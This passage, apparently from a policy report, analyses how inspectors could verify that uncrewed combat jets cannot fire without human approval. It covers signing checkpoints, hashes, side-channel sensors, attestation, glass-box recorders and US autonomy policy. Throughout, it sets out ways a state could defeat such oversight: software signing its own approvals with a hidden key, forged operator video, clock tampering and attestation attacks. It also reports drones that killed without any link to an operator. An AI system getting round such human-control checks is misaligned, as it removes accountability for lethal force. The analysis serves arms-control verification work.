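- *The build.* The program in the checkpoint has to match the code that they read, which is the problem that defeated British engineers for years with Huawei's equipment.
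- *Other routes to the weapon.* A jet may have an emergency jettison circuit, a connector for ground tests or a maintenance mode. Any of these could bypass the gate.

Keys are probably the hardest item on this list. If the owner hides a copy of the private key in the closed mission computer, the software can sign its own attack approvals, and the checkpoint will accept them as genuine. Inspectors can't search the closed computer for a copy, so they would have to watch a sealed signing device create the key and satisfy themselves that the key can't leave the device.

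The operator's console may also be somewhere inspectors can't visit, such as the cockpit of the F-22 from which a pilot directed a Fury in October 2026. If the F-22's computers held the key, inspectors would have to trust the software of a second secret aircraft. A small separate device with its own screen and button would avoid this, but the pilot would have to use it during a fight. The air force would also need a way to replace lost or captured devices without also being able to load a key for the software.

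### Does a standard interface make this easier?

The CCA programme already divides its aircraft into something like zones. The Department of the Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) assigns "flight autonomy", which covers the primary flight functions, to the aircraft's manufacturer and "mission autonomy" to a software supplier.

Outsiders can also read more about the boundary than they could a year ago. The Air Force announced the public release of A-GRA on 28 July 2026, according to *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* (Smith, 2026). A related standard for command messages, the U.S. Air Force's *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026), is on a public website with its full message definitions.

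These standards describe only what passes between components. The Open Architecture Management Office's *OAM Brochure* explains that Open Mission Systems, an older Air Force standard, requires contractors to document their products' external interfaces but not the inner workings. This is close to what a quarantine zone needs. Suppliers used to such rules would probably find zones easier to accept than full disclosure, but this is an inference, since none of these documents mentions arms control.

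But the boundary may be in the wrong place for an inspector. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* says the aim is to separate mission systems from safety-critical ones, so engineers can update mission software without affecting airworthiness. That protects the wings and engine from faults in the mission software. If weapons control is on the mission side, though, the separation doesn't keep mission software from controlling the missiles. The public descriptions don't specify what path the release command takes in a CCA.

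For older aircraft, Louden (2024) shows a "sidecar" of new mission equipment beside the existing mission computer and the flight-critical processing. The link between the sidecar and the existing systems would be a natural place for a checkpoint, but only if every weapon command crossed it.

The interface to the weapons is also less open than the interface to the autonomy software. The U.S. Air Force's *Weapon Open System Architecture (WOSA)* outlines one standard for the inside of missiles and bombs and two for connecting them to aircraft, but lists all three as not yet available. *Mission Systems ASE Architecture Review Board* (Liu and Noble, 2026), an Air Force briefing from June, gives October as the planned date for WOSA's public release.

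An inspector with a complete set of published messages still wouldn't know which ones a particular jet accepts. UCI lets programmes pick the messages they need, and it doesn't prescribe the hardware, the operating system or the way messages travel. Liu and Noble add that programmes write their own extensions. An extension could be a command to fire that appears in no public document.

The weapons standard, WOSA, offers one useful precedent. According to Liu and Noble, it requires a third party to check that a weapon complies, and the Air Force has a laboratory for this. The laboratory works for the buyer and checks compliance with an engineering standard, not with promises made to a rival. Still, its existence suggests that someone other than the manufacturer can test a weapon's interfaces without redesigning the weapon.

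### The operator approves what the closed system displays

Even if the inspectors check everything on their list and confirm that the jet can't fire without an operator's signature, the operator still relies on a picture produced by the closed software. If the mission autonomy labels an airliner as a bomber, the operator may sign an order to shoot it down, and the checkpoint will let the order through because the signature is valid.

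This can happen without deception. Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, describes Sidekick as presenting combined sensor data and recommendations to the operator. Such software has to leave things out because nobody could look at all the raw data in time. A network that selects which tracks to show, and in what order, considerably influences which ones the operator attacks. A state that wanted to control the decision could program the software to display whatever would get the operator's approval.

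Engineers could narrow this gap by giving the operator some information that doesn't pass through the mission autonomy. For instance, an open receiver could pick up civil transponder signals and send them to the signing device, which would warn the operator if an airliner was near the target. A raw camera image would be more informative, but the sensor that took it is likely to be among the most secret parts of the jet.

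There is a similar gap after launch, because a checkpoint in the aircraft does not control what the weapon does in flight. An AIM-120 uses its own radar to find its target in the last part of its flight, so the missile's software also affects what it hits. The plans in Liu and Noble for the next version of WOSA include work on swarming weapons and on AI that would change a damaged weapon's guidance in flight. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) consider a total ban on military AI unworkable, but argue that states could prohibit some uses if it was clear which uses they had banned and if they could verify compliance. For a combat jet, a clear rule would have to say whether "control of the weapon" ends when the missile leaves the aircraft.

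### Looking for AI chips

Mittelsteadt suggests that if a state won't show any code, inspectors look for AI chips, which are processors designed for the many multiplications that neural networks need. A weapons subsystem with no such chip, and no connection to one, would probably not be under AI control. A quick look at a circuit board would reveal little about the design.

He relied on a forecast that specialised chips would soon make up 70% of the processors in AI systems. He acknowledged that ordinary processors can also run AI, but thought this mattered mainly for small drones. It now looks like a serious problem for combat jets too. The experimental collision-avoidance networks described earlier had about 13,000 weights each. To run one 50 times a second, a computer must do about 650,000 multiplications a second, and one core of an ordinary processor can do billions. Even a network with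 ten million weights would need only about 500 million. Networks that interpret images can be far larger, but a network that decides when to fire might not be, if it uses tracks that another computer has already produced.

Inspectors are also likely to make the opposite mistake and infer AI from hardware that isn't running it. Many recent laptop processors include a section for neural networks whether or not the owner uses it, and graphics processors are useful for ordinary radar calculations. The Air Force also wants hardware to reveal less about its software. Liu and Noble list "any compliant software runs on any compliant hardware" as an advantage of the Air Force's mission-systems standard, and describe early plans to run such software on the F-35's existing processor.

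Inspectors would do better to limit what the open zone can hold. A checkpoint might use a processor with 32 kilobytes of memory. That memory could still hold a very small neural network, but inspectors could read and account for every byte.

### Hashes and scrambled code

Inspectors also need to know whether the checkpoint changes after they leave. They could check this with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. In Mittelsteadt's example, SHA-256 reduces the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis to 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody can practically work back from the hash to the file or find another file with the same hash. Inspectors could take the hash home and compare it with a new one a year later without possessing any secret software.

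A hash shows that something has changed but not what. This limitation would be a constant nuisance for a whole aircraft that gets frequent updates, but it is more manageable for a checkpoint that its owner rarely needs to change.

The hash of a very short file can also reveal the file's contents. If a settings file contains only "approval required" or "approval not required", an inspector can hash both versions and see which one matches. The owner can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

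The bigger difficulty is that a rigged computer asked to hash its own code could store the right answer and repeat it. Inspectors can make this harder by sending a new random number each time and asking for the hash of that number and the code together. But the computer could keep a copy of the approved code in spare memory, hash the copy and run something else. To rule this out, inspectors would have to read the memory with their own equipment or account for all of it.

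Mittelsteadt imagines a device that periodically recalculates the hash and broadcasts it to an observer. It could reveal a change within hours instead of at the next inspection. In a war, though, the transmissions might help an enemy find the jet, so the owner would probably switch the device off when the other side most wanted its readings.

Mittelsteadt also suggests *code obfuscation*, which scrambles a program so that people can't understand it but it still works. Inspectors could then keep a copy for later comparison, though this protects the owner less well than hashes do. Mittelsteadt cites a DARPA estimate that experts could undo the best methods of the time with about a day's work. Even with better scrambling, a rival with a working copy could run it against thousands of simulated opponents to find out how to beat it.

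### Listening to the processor

Processors give off weak radio waves in a pattern that depends on the instructions they are carrying out. Mittelsteadt proposes fixing a sensor next to an inspected computer to learn its normal patterns and report unfamiliar ones. He cites an experiment that detected malicious software more than 99% of the time.

In *IDEA*, Khan, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues (2019) ran that experiment on machines much simpler than a combat jet. They recorded the emissions of a clean device, cut the recording into short pieces and stored these as a dictionary. They tried to rebuild new recordings from those pieces, and the system raised an alarm if the rebuilt version matched the new recording poorly.

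Three of the tests used an Arduino Uno, a hobbyist circuit board with a 16-megahertz processor, to control a syringe pump, a soldering iron and a robotic arm. For each device, the system correctly classified all 25 clean runs and all 25 runs with an attack. This is a good result, but detecting 25 attacks out of 25 is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 11%, at the 95% confidence level used earlier for flight hours.

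Other tests with a programmable chip are more relevant to treaty cheating because they included small changes to a program's own code. For two of the three programs, the system could catch every such change with false alarms in at most 1% of clean runs. For the third, catching every change meant false alarms in up to 12% of clean runs. At that rate, an aircraft sensor making one check a minute would raise about seven false alarms an hour.

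Noise made the results much worse. Khan and colleagues measured performance with a score that is 100% for a perfect detector and 50% for guessing. The score was 99.6% when the signal was 100 times as powerful as the noise, but 67% when it was about three times as powerful. Miller, Makrakis and colleagues later reported scores above 93% with noise about ten times as powerful as the signal (*Detecting Code Injections in Noisy Environments Through EM Signal Analysis*, 2022). A fighter's radar and jammers would still be a severe test. Khan and colleagues also left large programs and processors with several cores to future work.

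The researchers also assumed that an outsider had attacked the device and that its owner had provided an honest reference. In an arms inspection, the owner is the suspect and could include the forbidden behaviour in the reference recording. Inspectors would have to make the recording themselves after checking the code. The owner would worry about what else the sensor picked up, since attackers have used such emissions to extract cryptographic keys. A sensor next to the signing device might expose the key that keeps the software from approving its own attacks.

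This again favours a small checkpoint over a whole aircraft, because a simple processor that runs one short program is similar to the devices on which the method worked. However, the sensor could detect a hidden function only once it ran, so a function designed to run only in wartime would trigger no alarm before then.

### Proofs that come from the chip

*Hardware attestation* makes a chip report what software it is running. When the computer starts, a protected part of the chip hashes the software before it runs. An inspector sends a new random number, and the chip signs the number and the hash with a private key that the manufacturer built in. If the signature is valid and the hash matches that of the approved software, the inspector has evidence, without seeing the software, that it started on a genuine chip.

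Cloud companies already offer this technology to customers who don't want a data centre's owner to see their data, often with only a small loss of speed. Baker and colleagues note that some of these security features are common in AI chips, but list severe problems with using them between rival states, including suppliers that one side doesn't trust.

The owner's physical access to the chip is a serious weakness. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed equipment costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted keys that let them forge attestations from Intel chips. The manufacturers don't promise protection against such physical attacks. A cloud customer may consider an attack like this unlikely, but an air force has the jets, laboratories and time to attempt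 one.

One remedy would be a chip that both sides have examined. Baker and colleagues call for open designs for the security features and a way to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches its published design. Both are still research problems, but they should be easier to solve for a tiny checkpoint processor than for the AI chips that Baker and colleagues have in mind.

A *zero-knowledge proof* avoids trusting the chip by relying on mathematics. It lets the owner prove that a secret program produced a certain result without revealing the program. One common type works roughly like this:

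1. The owner runs the program, records every step and publishes a hash that fixes the record, so that nobody can change it later.
2. The owner's computer converts the record into polynomials, the kind of formula that draws a smooth curve. If every step followed the rules of the program, a certain equation between the curves holds at every point.
3. The inspector picks a few points at random, and the owner reveals the values there. Added random numbers keep these values from giving away the program.

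If even one step in the record is false, the equation fails at almost every point, because two different polynomials of degree 999 can agree at no more than 999 points. If the inspector picks points at random from a million, a false record has less than a 0.1% chance of passing one check and about one chance in a billion of passing three.

Instead of relying on the sealed computer described earlier, the owner could search the secret code for routes to the release signal and use such a proof to show that the result was correct. Researchers have done this for simple kinds of analysis on small programs. The inspector would still need to know that the proof covered the same code that was in the jet.

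Making the proof can take thousands of times as much computing as running the program. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues reported needing up to 15 minutes to prove one answer from a language model with 13 billion weights. The computing required has fallen quickly since then. In May 2025 the company Succinct reported that it could prove most batches of transactions on the Ethereum network in under 12 seconds, but it used well over a hundred graphics processors for work that an ordinary computer does in about a second. A jet couldn't carry that much equipment to prove every decision of its mission autonomy. Proving that a checkpoint had tested one signature takes far less computing, and a computer on the ground could do it after the flight.

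Neither technique is ready for arms control. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes two approaches to confidential computing that outsiders could verify. In its summary of the report, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that a system that works at scale may take a few years of intense effort, and doubts that industry alone will reach the level of security that states demand. Baker and colleagues expect determined states to be able to get around the technical methods until the methods improve substantially. This research is mainly about large AI systems in data centres, so an aircraft version would need further work.

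Even a perfect proof covers only the program and its input data. The owner could run the approved software on one computer, with recorded radar data and an approval prepared in advance, while another computer flew the jet and fired its missiles. To connect the proof to a real shot, the radar and the operator's device would each need a protected key to sign its data. Inspectors would still have to check those keys and trace the wiring to confirm that the release mechanism accepted commands only from the computer that made the proof.

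## Could human control be proved after an attack?

In 2013, Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking individual attacks because they thought nobody could show that a weapon's software has no autonomous option. A state would record every attack by an uncrewed weapon, seal the record immediately and open it later if a treaty body asked. The avionics would stay closed to outsiders, and the air force could update its software freely. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann 2024) restates the scheme with some additions.

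### Black boxes and glass boxes

The scheme uses two kinds of recorder. *Black boxes* hold the full records and stay with the state. *Glass boxes* hold only cryptographic hashes and times, and their hardware and software are open to inspectors. An attack would go through these steps:

1. *Recording the order.* The console saves what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. Both people might carry physical keys that contain these codes, and the weapon wouldn't work without them.
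2. *Sealing the record.* A glass box at the console stores a hash of the record with the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call this pair a *use-of-force identifier*.
3. *Recording the shot.* A glass box on the aircraft detects the launch and stores its time, along with a hash of the aircraft's own data.
4. *Linking the two.* Right after the shot, the console sends its identifier to the aircraft over the normal radio link, and the aircraft's glass box stores it.
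5. *Collecting the codes.* Inspectors from the treaty body periodically download the contents of the glass boxes and check that the boxes still work. Altmann adds that the state could also gather the codes on a national server for the treaty body to download remotely.
6. *Checking.* Months later, the treaty body requests the full record of an attack, calculates its hash and compares the result with the hash it already has.

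Altmann would have the treaty body wait until an attack's record no longer matters to the fighting before checking it, though probably not much longer than a year. The body could choose attacks at random or ask about suspicious ones, such as an attack that seemed too fast for a human. He expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks.

Gubrud and Altmann conclude that a leak of the treaty body's database would reveal no useful intelligence. This is a little too optimistic, because the identifiers include times as well as hashes. An enemy who obtained the identifiers could count a country's attacks and see when each took place, including any the enemy hadn't noticed.

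### One shot, second by second

Suppose an operator on the ground orders an uncrewed jet to fire at one particular track. The times here are invented.

| Time | Event | What the entry shows if the equipment is honest |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00.0 | The operator gives the command, and the console's glass box stores the time and a hash of the record | A registered console issued a command at this time |
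| 12:00:01.4 | The missile leaves, and the aircraft's glass box stores the time and a hash of the aircraft's data | This aircraft fired 1.4 seconds after the command |
| 12:00:01.6 | The console's identifier reaches the aircraft | The aircraft was in contact with that console around the time of the shot |
| Months later | The state hands over the console record, and its hash matches | Inspectors are looking at the record that the console sealed on the day |

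If everything matches, the records prove at best that a human command preceded a recorded attack. They don't prove that the jet has no autonomous mode, because a jet with such a mode switched off would leave the same entries. Proof that the command came from a human depends on the video and the keys, because the glass box can't identify who or what pressed the button.

The records can also fail to match, and each kind of failure has an innocent explanation as well as a guilty one.

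Suppose the aircraft's glass box records the weapon's release at 11:59:58.9, 1.1 seconds before the operator's command. If the clocks agree, the command can't have caused the shot, and the operator may have approved an attack that the software had already carried out. But an ordinary quartz clock can drift by about 20 parts per million, or 1.7 seconds a day, so a day without correction could reverse the order of events in a record nobody had tampered with. Inspectors would have to compare the two clocks before they accused anyone.

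*The console's identifier is missing from the aircraft's records.* The inspectors can't show that the jet was in contact with the console. If the console's own glass box has a matching entry, a radio fault is a plausible explanation. If it doesn't, there is no evidence that anyone ordered the shot, and the state has much more to explain.

*The record doesn't match its hash.* The record the state handed over differs from the one the console sealed. A forger may have replaced the whole video, or a failing disk may have changed a single bit. The state has lost its proof of human control, but the mismatch doesn't prove that the attack was autonomous. Storing several copies in different places would help, because the state needs only one intact copy.

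### Fabricated records

A record can match its hash even if it was false when it was written. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a design for logging what AI agents do, claims to prove only that a record existed and is intact. The threats it lists include unclear human approvals and a mismatch between the action a person approved and the one the system carried out.

A cheating state could write console software that chose the target, issued the command and generated a video of an operator's hands. The console would hash all this at the time of the attack, so the records would match their hashes in any later check. The rest of the record, including the sensor images, could be genuine, which would make the forgery harder to spot.

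Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave a command. The physical keys they propose help only if operators remove them at the end of their shifts. A glass box could also display a new random number in view of the camera, which would rule out footage prepared in advance but not video that a computer generated on the spot.

*A-Tag* (November 2026) describes a prototype that addresses part of this problem. Software can use a valid key stored in a device to sign documents with nobody present, so the prototype checks for a live person before a protected chip signs the hash. It deliberately doesn't identify the person, so a weapons console would still need the operator's key. The prototype runs on ordinary consumer devices, but a state that built its own consoles would have far more opportunity to tamper with the sensor that detects the person.

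The forger also needs the aircraft to receive the console's identifier. If a state wanted autonomy so its jets could fight through jamming, shots fired while the link was jammed would still leave no identifier on the aircraft. The forgery works best when the link is good, so it would mainly suit a state that wanted faster attacks or fewer operators.

### Approval without judgement

Even a genuine recording may show a person pressing a button without thinking. An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft argues that an officer who approves an AI-generated target only ratifies a recommendation "whose premises they cannot inspect".

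Gubrud and Altmann propose a strict standard for the operator's console. The operator might have to take one unmistakable action to select the target and another to start the attack. The commander would have to hold fire without enough information to tell combatants from civilians independently of the machine's assessment and preprocessed data. Air combat beyond visual range probably could not meet this standard, because a radar track is already heavily processed. A treaty for combat jets would probably have to allow some processing and specify how much.

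The records would at least expose the worst cases. If an operator approved 60 targets in a row after looking at each for two seconds, inspectors could see this from the times and the video. They could also detect a blanket order. Suppose that at 12:00 the operator authorised attacks on any aircraft in a zone, and the jet fired at 12:40. The authorisation came before the shot, but the record of the command would show that the operator never saw the target.

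*Building a Cryptographic Flight Recorder for Military AI*, a draft that the VeritasChain Standards Organization published in 2026, includes the length of the human review in the sealed evidence. In its sample code, however, the function that logs a commander's approval marks the damage estimate and the legal assessment as reviewed unless the programmer specifies otherwise. It also accepts whatever start and end times the rest of the software supplies. A permanent, tamper-evident record could therefore list a damage estimate as reviewed when the commander never opened it.

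### Attacks that leave no record

Random checks can cover only attacks that the glass boxes recorded. Suppose a state records 400 attacks and forges 20 of the records crudely enough for an inspector to notice. If the treaty body requests 30 records at random, it has about an 80% chance of picking at least one of those forgeries. Someone else has to report any attack that has no record.

The most obvious way to keep an attack off the list is to use an unregistered weapon. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon. Altmann also proposes exchanging photographs and data about each type, visiting bases and sending observers to military exercises. These measures are reasonably promising for jets, which are large and need runways or launch equipment. Consoles are much easier to hide, since a tablet in an F-22 cockpit was enough to command a drone in 2025.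 But a hidden console could not produce a registered identifier, so any shot it ordered from a registered jet would stand out.

Whether human control could be proved after an attack depends on how the aircraft's glass box detects a launch. Gubrud and Altmann would let it detect the launch independently, rely on a signal from the weapon system, or do both. If it relied only on the signal, software could hide a launch by not sending one. A separate sensor that detects the missile leaving its launcher would be much safer.

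Combat jets create another difficulty because crewed fighters carry the same AIM-120 missiles as uncrewed ones. If an enemy reported an attack with no identifier, the accused state could say that the pilot of a nearby F-22 had fired. To test this claim, the treaty body would need a record of the crewed fighters' shots, but the scheme doesn't cover those fighters.

*Jamming* can leave the record of a legitimate attack incomplete. In the example, an enemy who started jamming at 12:00:01.5 would be too late to stop the order or the missile but could keep the identifier from reaching the aircraft. The console could resend the identifier once the link returned, but by then someone would have had time to fabricate it.

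The link may also be cut deliberately. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Gerald Mako, Small Wars Journal, 2026) discusses a Ukrainian drone developer's claim that, in about mid-2024, ten drones cut their own communications, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them. Ukraine hasn't confirmed the claim. Mako warns that weapons like these may leave no operator logs or video, which makes a violation easy to deny. Under the glass-box scheme, a missing console entry would count against the state, but only if the drones were registered and their recorders survived.

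*Clock tampering* is a subtler way to cheat. Suppose the software fires at 12:00:00 and an operator presses the button five seconds later. If technicians have set the console's clock ten seconds slow, the console stamps the command as 11:59:55, and the operator appears to have pressed the button before the software fired. Inspectors could seal the clocks and test them on each visit, but someone might still interfere with the signal that sets the time.

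Sealing the console's record the moment the operator gave the command, and sending the record's identifier with the command, would reduce both the jamming problem and the clock problem. The aircraft's glass box would store the identifier before the missile left. If the box worked properly, the sequence of its entries would show whether the command came before the launch, even if the console's clock was wrong. Jamming that began after the command arrived could no longer block the identifier. The console could seal a second record later to cover what happened after the command.

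When an aircraft is lost, its glass box is lost too. If inspectors collected the codes once a month and an enemy shot down a jet on the 29th day, four weeks of release records could disappear. The console's entries would survive, so the state could still show that somebody had given commands, but it could not show when the jet had fired.

The same problem arises whenever a weapon destroys itself in the attack, as an exploding drone does. Altmann proposes that such a weapon send its data to the control station just before it strikes. The station would store the data and calculate both hashes. This saves the evidence but removes a useful cross-check, because both hashes now come from equipment in one place. The weapon also needs a working link in its last seconds, when it is close to the target and probably to the enemy's jammers. Altmann says the rules for such weapons still have to be worked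 out.

### Refusing to open the records

The scheme can't force a state to hand anything over. A state would rarely lose a war crimes case because of its own records, and commanders who feared such a case might falsely claim that the archive had been destroyed, for example in a fire.

Honest states would also have a reason to withhold the record, because it would reveal military secrets. Delaying its release by a year would protect the plan of a particular battle, but the record would also contain the fighter's radar picture, and that radar may stay in service for decades. If the operator was an F-22 pilot, the video would show the inside of a second secret aircraft.

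Gubrud and Altmann therefore expect the state to reveal only selected details. A single hash of the whole record doesn't allow this, because inspectors need every bit of the record to recalculate it. Instead, the console could divide the record into ten parts, hash each part and then hash the list of ten hashes. The glass box would store only the final hash. The state could later hand over the command, the times and the operator's video, but give only the hashes of the parts that contain radar images. Inspectors could still confirm that everything they received belonged to the sealed record. Without the radar images, however, they could establish that a person gave the order but not whether it was reasonable.

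Refusing these requests would be stronger evidence of cheating than refusing to open the source code, since the state would have agreed to the requests in advance and could limit what each one revealed. The treaty's members would still have to decide how to respond. Gubrud and Altmann mention consultations, a formal inquiry and, for serious strategic threats, the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia and China can each veto a resolution.

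### The exception for defensive weapons

Some weapons have to fire faster than a person can decide. A missile travelling at 900 metres per second that appears five kilometres from a ship arrives in less than six seconds. Altmann would exempt close-in defences such as Phalanx, an American gun system with an automatic mode for shooting at incoming missiles.

Gubrud and Altmann set narrow conditions for the exemption. The weapon must protect a place or vehicle with people in it, and an accountable human must supervise it. If there is time for a human to decide, the weapon must wait for that decision until an automatic response becomes unavoidable for safety. It may never attack people automatically. These weapons would also have glass boxes, so inspectors could check who was responsible for switching them on.

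An uncrewed jet couldn't use the exemption to protect itself, because nobody is aboard. A setting that let it fire without approval when an enemy had jammed its link would therefore break the rule, even if engineers had added the setting only for self-defence. A jet that escorts a crewed fighter and shoots down a missile aimed at the pilot might qualify for the exemption, but it could use much the same software to attack the aircraft that launched the missile. Gubrud and Altmann think narrow exceptions wouldn't be particularly difficult to verify, which seems right for a gun bolted to a ship but less so for an escort jet.

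### Investigating without the owner's help

All of this assumes that the state cooperates. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, proposes that investigators also use evidence the state can't withhold. They could measure how quickly weapons reacted, study how large groups of drones responded to events, and take apart crashed drones, which may contain flight logs, images and software. If a drone seems unable to receive commands, that would be strong evidence of autonomy.

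Some of these clues are weaker than they look. Kallenborn notes that hundreds of drones may only be following routes people programmed beforehand. A small neural network can run without a specialised AI chip, though Kallenborn treats the absence of one as strong evidence that a weapon can't operate autonomously.

After a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, Ukrainian investigators examined debris from that attack and others in the city. Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026) reports that they found small Nvidia computers but no antennas. Officials said the computer's unencrypted memory contained terrain pictures for navigation and code showing which objects the drone had learned to recognise and attack, such as propane tanks. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same investigation, adds that the drone flew in a group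 of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals.

The evidence is fairly strong because the clues support each other. A missing antenna alone could mean that a pilot steered the drone through a fibre-optic cable, or that it was flying to fixed coordinates. The camera and the target-recognition code make fixed coordinates unlikely. But the investigators work for one side in the war, and the debris they showed reporters came from two other drones. People chose the gas station before launch, and the drone is believed to have picked only the exact object to hit. Whether that breaks a rule about human control depends on whether the rule counts the gas station or the propane tank as the target.

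A combat jet would be much harder to investigate. It needs a radio link for other purposes, so investigators couldn't tell from its antenna who approved a shot. Its computers would have encryption and anti-tamper protection, and Kallenborn warns that advanced military drones may also destroy their own data. The jet may fire from tens of kilometres away and fly home, leaving investigators with only pieces of a missile that a crewed fighter could also have launched.

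### No known test by a state

No state is publicly known to have tested the glass-box scheme. Gubrud and Altmann called it a "conceptual sketch" in 2013. In 2024, Altmann wrote that it still needed development and testing, and that nobody had systematically studied how to cheat it. He suggested that engineers start with simulations and that states then cooperate on hardware tests, as Britain and Norway did with equipment for inspecting warheads.

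Individual parts are more developed. *Black Block Recorder* (White, Caiazza and colleagues, 2019) describes a recorder for robots that protects its logs with a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single member can secretly rewrite. The VeritasChain draft links each entry to the hash of the previous one, so deleting an entry breaks the chain. It also requires one human decision for every strike an AI recommends. Neither was designed for a state that controls every sensor feeding the recorder.

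Other recent proposals are meant to prove human control before an attack. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states might use protected hardware to prove to each other that their drones require a human in the loop. This would give the advance warning that glass boxes can't, but other states would again have to trust a chip held by the drone's owner.

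*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes to turn rules of engagement and mission plans into code that checks each action before a weapon takes it. Some kinds of attack would have to pass the checks of all the officers involved. The commander makes the judgement beforehand, and software applies it "at the speed of the system". Using such a system could breach a treaty that required a human to choose each target, even if the system produced excellent records. The paper leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

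Politics may be a bigger obstacle than engineering. *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts that detailed regulation of mobile AI devices such as weapons will face severe political challenges. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) recommends tamper-evident logs of what uncrewed aircraft perceive, decide and do. It notes that no rule yet requires such logs, although carmakers already have to keep comparable records, and says the first rule will probably follow an accident. Altmann thinks states could start without a treaty by depositing hashes of their recordings with an intermediary both sides trust, which could later confirm whether a recording was authentic.

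## What can regulation rest on while the avionics stay secret?

No rule now in force lets one country inspect another's combat jets to find out whether they can attack without a human. Governments review their own weapons, mostly in private. In November 2026, they couldn't agree to start negotiating a treaty.

### The Pentagon's directive

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which dates from 2012. It doesn't require a human to approve every attack, though many people, including some officers, believe it does. In 2021, a colonel working on defences against drones said that policy demanded a human "to authorize the engagement". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, quotes him and calls him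 "simply wrong".

The directive instead requires designs that leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force. A commander who sends a jet to attack any enemy aircraft in a certain area for an hour has arguably exercised that judgment. The version of January 2023 does set some outer limits. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what the commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask the operator. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, concludes that the Pentagon can't field autonomous weapons with no bounds in time or geography. (He led the group that drafted the original directive.)

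An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. If a later change to its algorithms, targets or operating environment takes it outside what they approved, it needs both approvals again. This is a sensible way to handle frequent software updates, but it relies on someone inside the department to decide whether a change goes beyond the original approval.

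The review also has two exemptions that a combat jet might fit. One covers semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". Whether a jet with a stored "approval not required" setting needs a review could therefore depend on what the Air Force intends the setting for. The other covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against objects, including aircraft, while an operator supervises. Scharre points out that this exemption was new in 2023 and, unlike the one for defending crewed vehicles, isn't limited to sudden or massed attacks. On its face, it would let an uncrewed jet choose and shoot at a threatening aircraft without senior review, which Altmann's proposed treaty would forbid.

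Outsiders don't know how the Pentagon has applied these rules to the CCA. In September 2023 a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department "cannot comment" on the review of any particular weapon. The directive itself is public, and its 2023 version includes a full-page flowchart of the decisions officials must make, according to Breaking Defense.

Congress sees a little more. The Pentagon can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need, but the defence act for 2026 requires it to tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver within 30 days. Each notice must give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, and may include a classified annex, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, an archive of AI laws. The duty covers only waivers, so if officials decide that a jet is semi-autonomous and needs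 no senior review, they don't have to send a notice. The directive requires them to document that decision, but only in the department's own records.

The directive may also change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for AI that people can control. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. An operator could do both without approving any attack in advance.

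A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite, asking how the department would reduce the danger if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgement (Gallego, 2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official who said that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". This is hard to reconcile with the directive's text. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was less worried about the update, but thought it would be useful for Congress to write the human role into law.

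CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. Annual revision makes sense for software that changes this quickly, but it gives foreign governments another reason not to treat the directive as a promise, since the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking them.

A law would be harder to change. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would put the existing review process into law, require systems to let operators intervene, and create a central record of failures and near misses. Systems would also have to keep records of their target selection data and logic, which an investigator would need after a suspicious attack. The House Armed Services Committee included an AI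 incident reporting programme in its own draft. But the Senate text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining it, and it relies on the Pentagon's operational test office for testing. The department had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

### Weapons reviews and the gap in EU law

International law already requires many states to examine new weapons. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but it has carried out similar reviews as a matter of policy since 1974, separately from Directive 3000.09.

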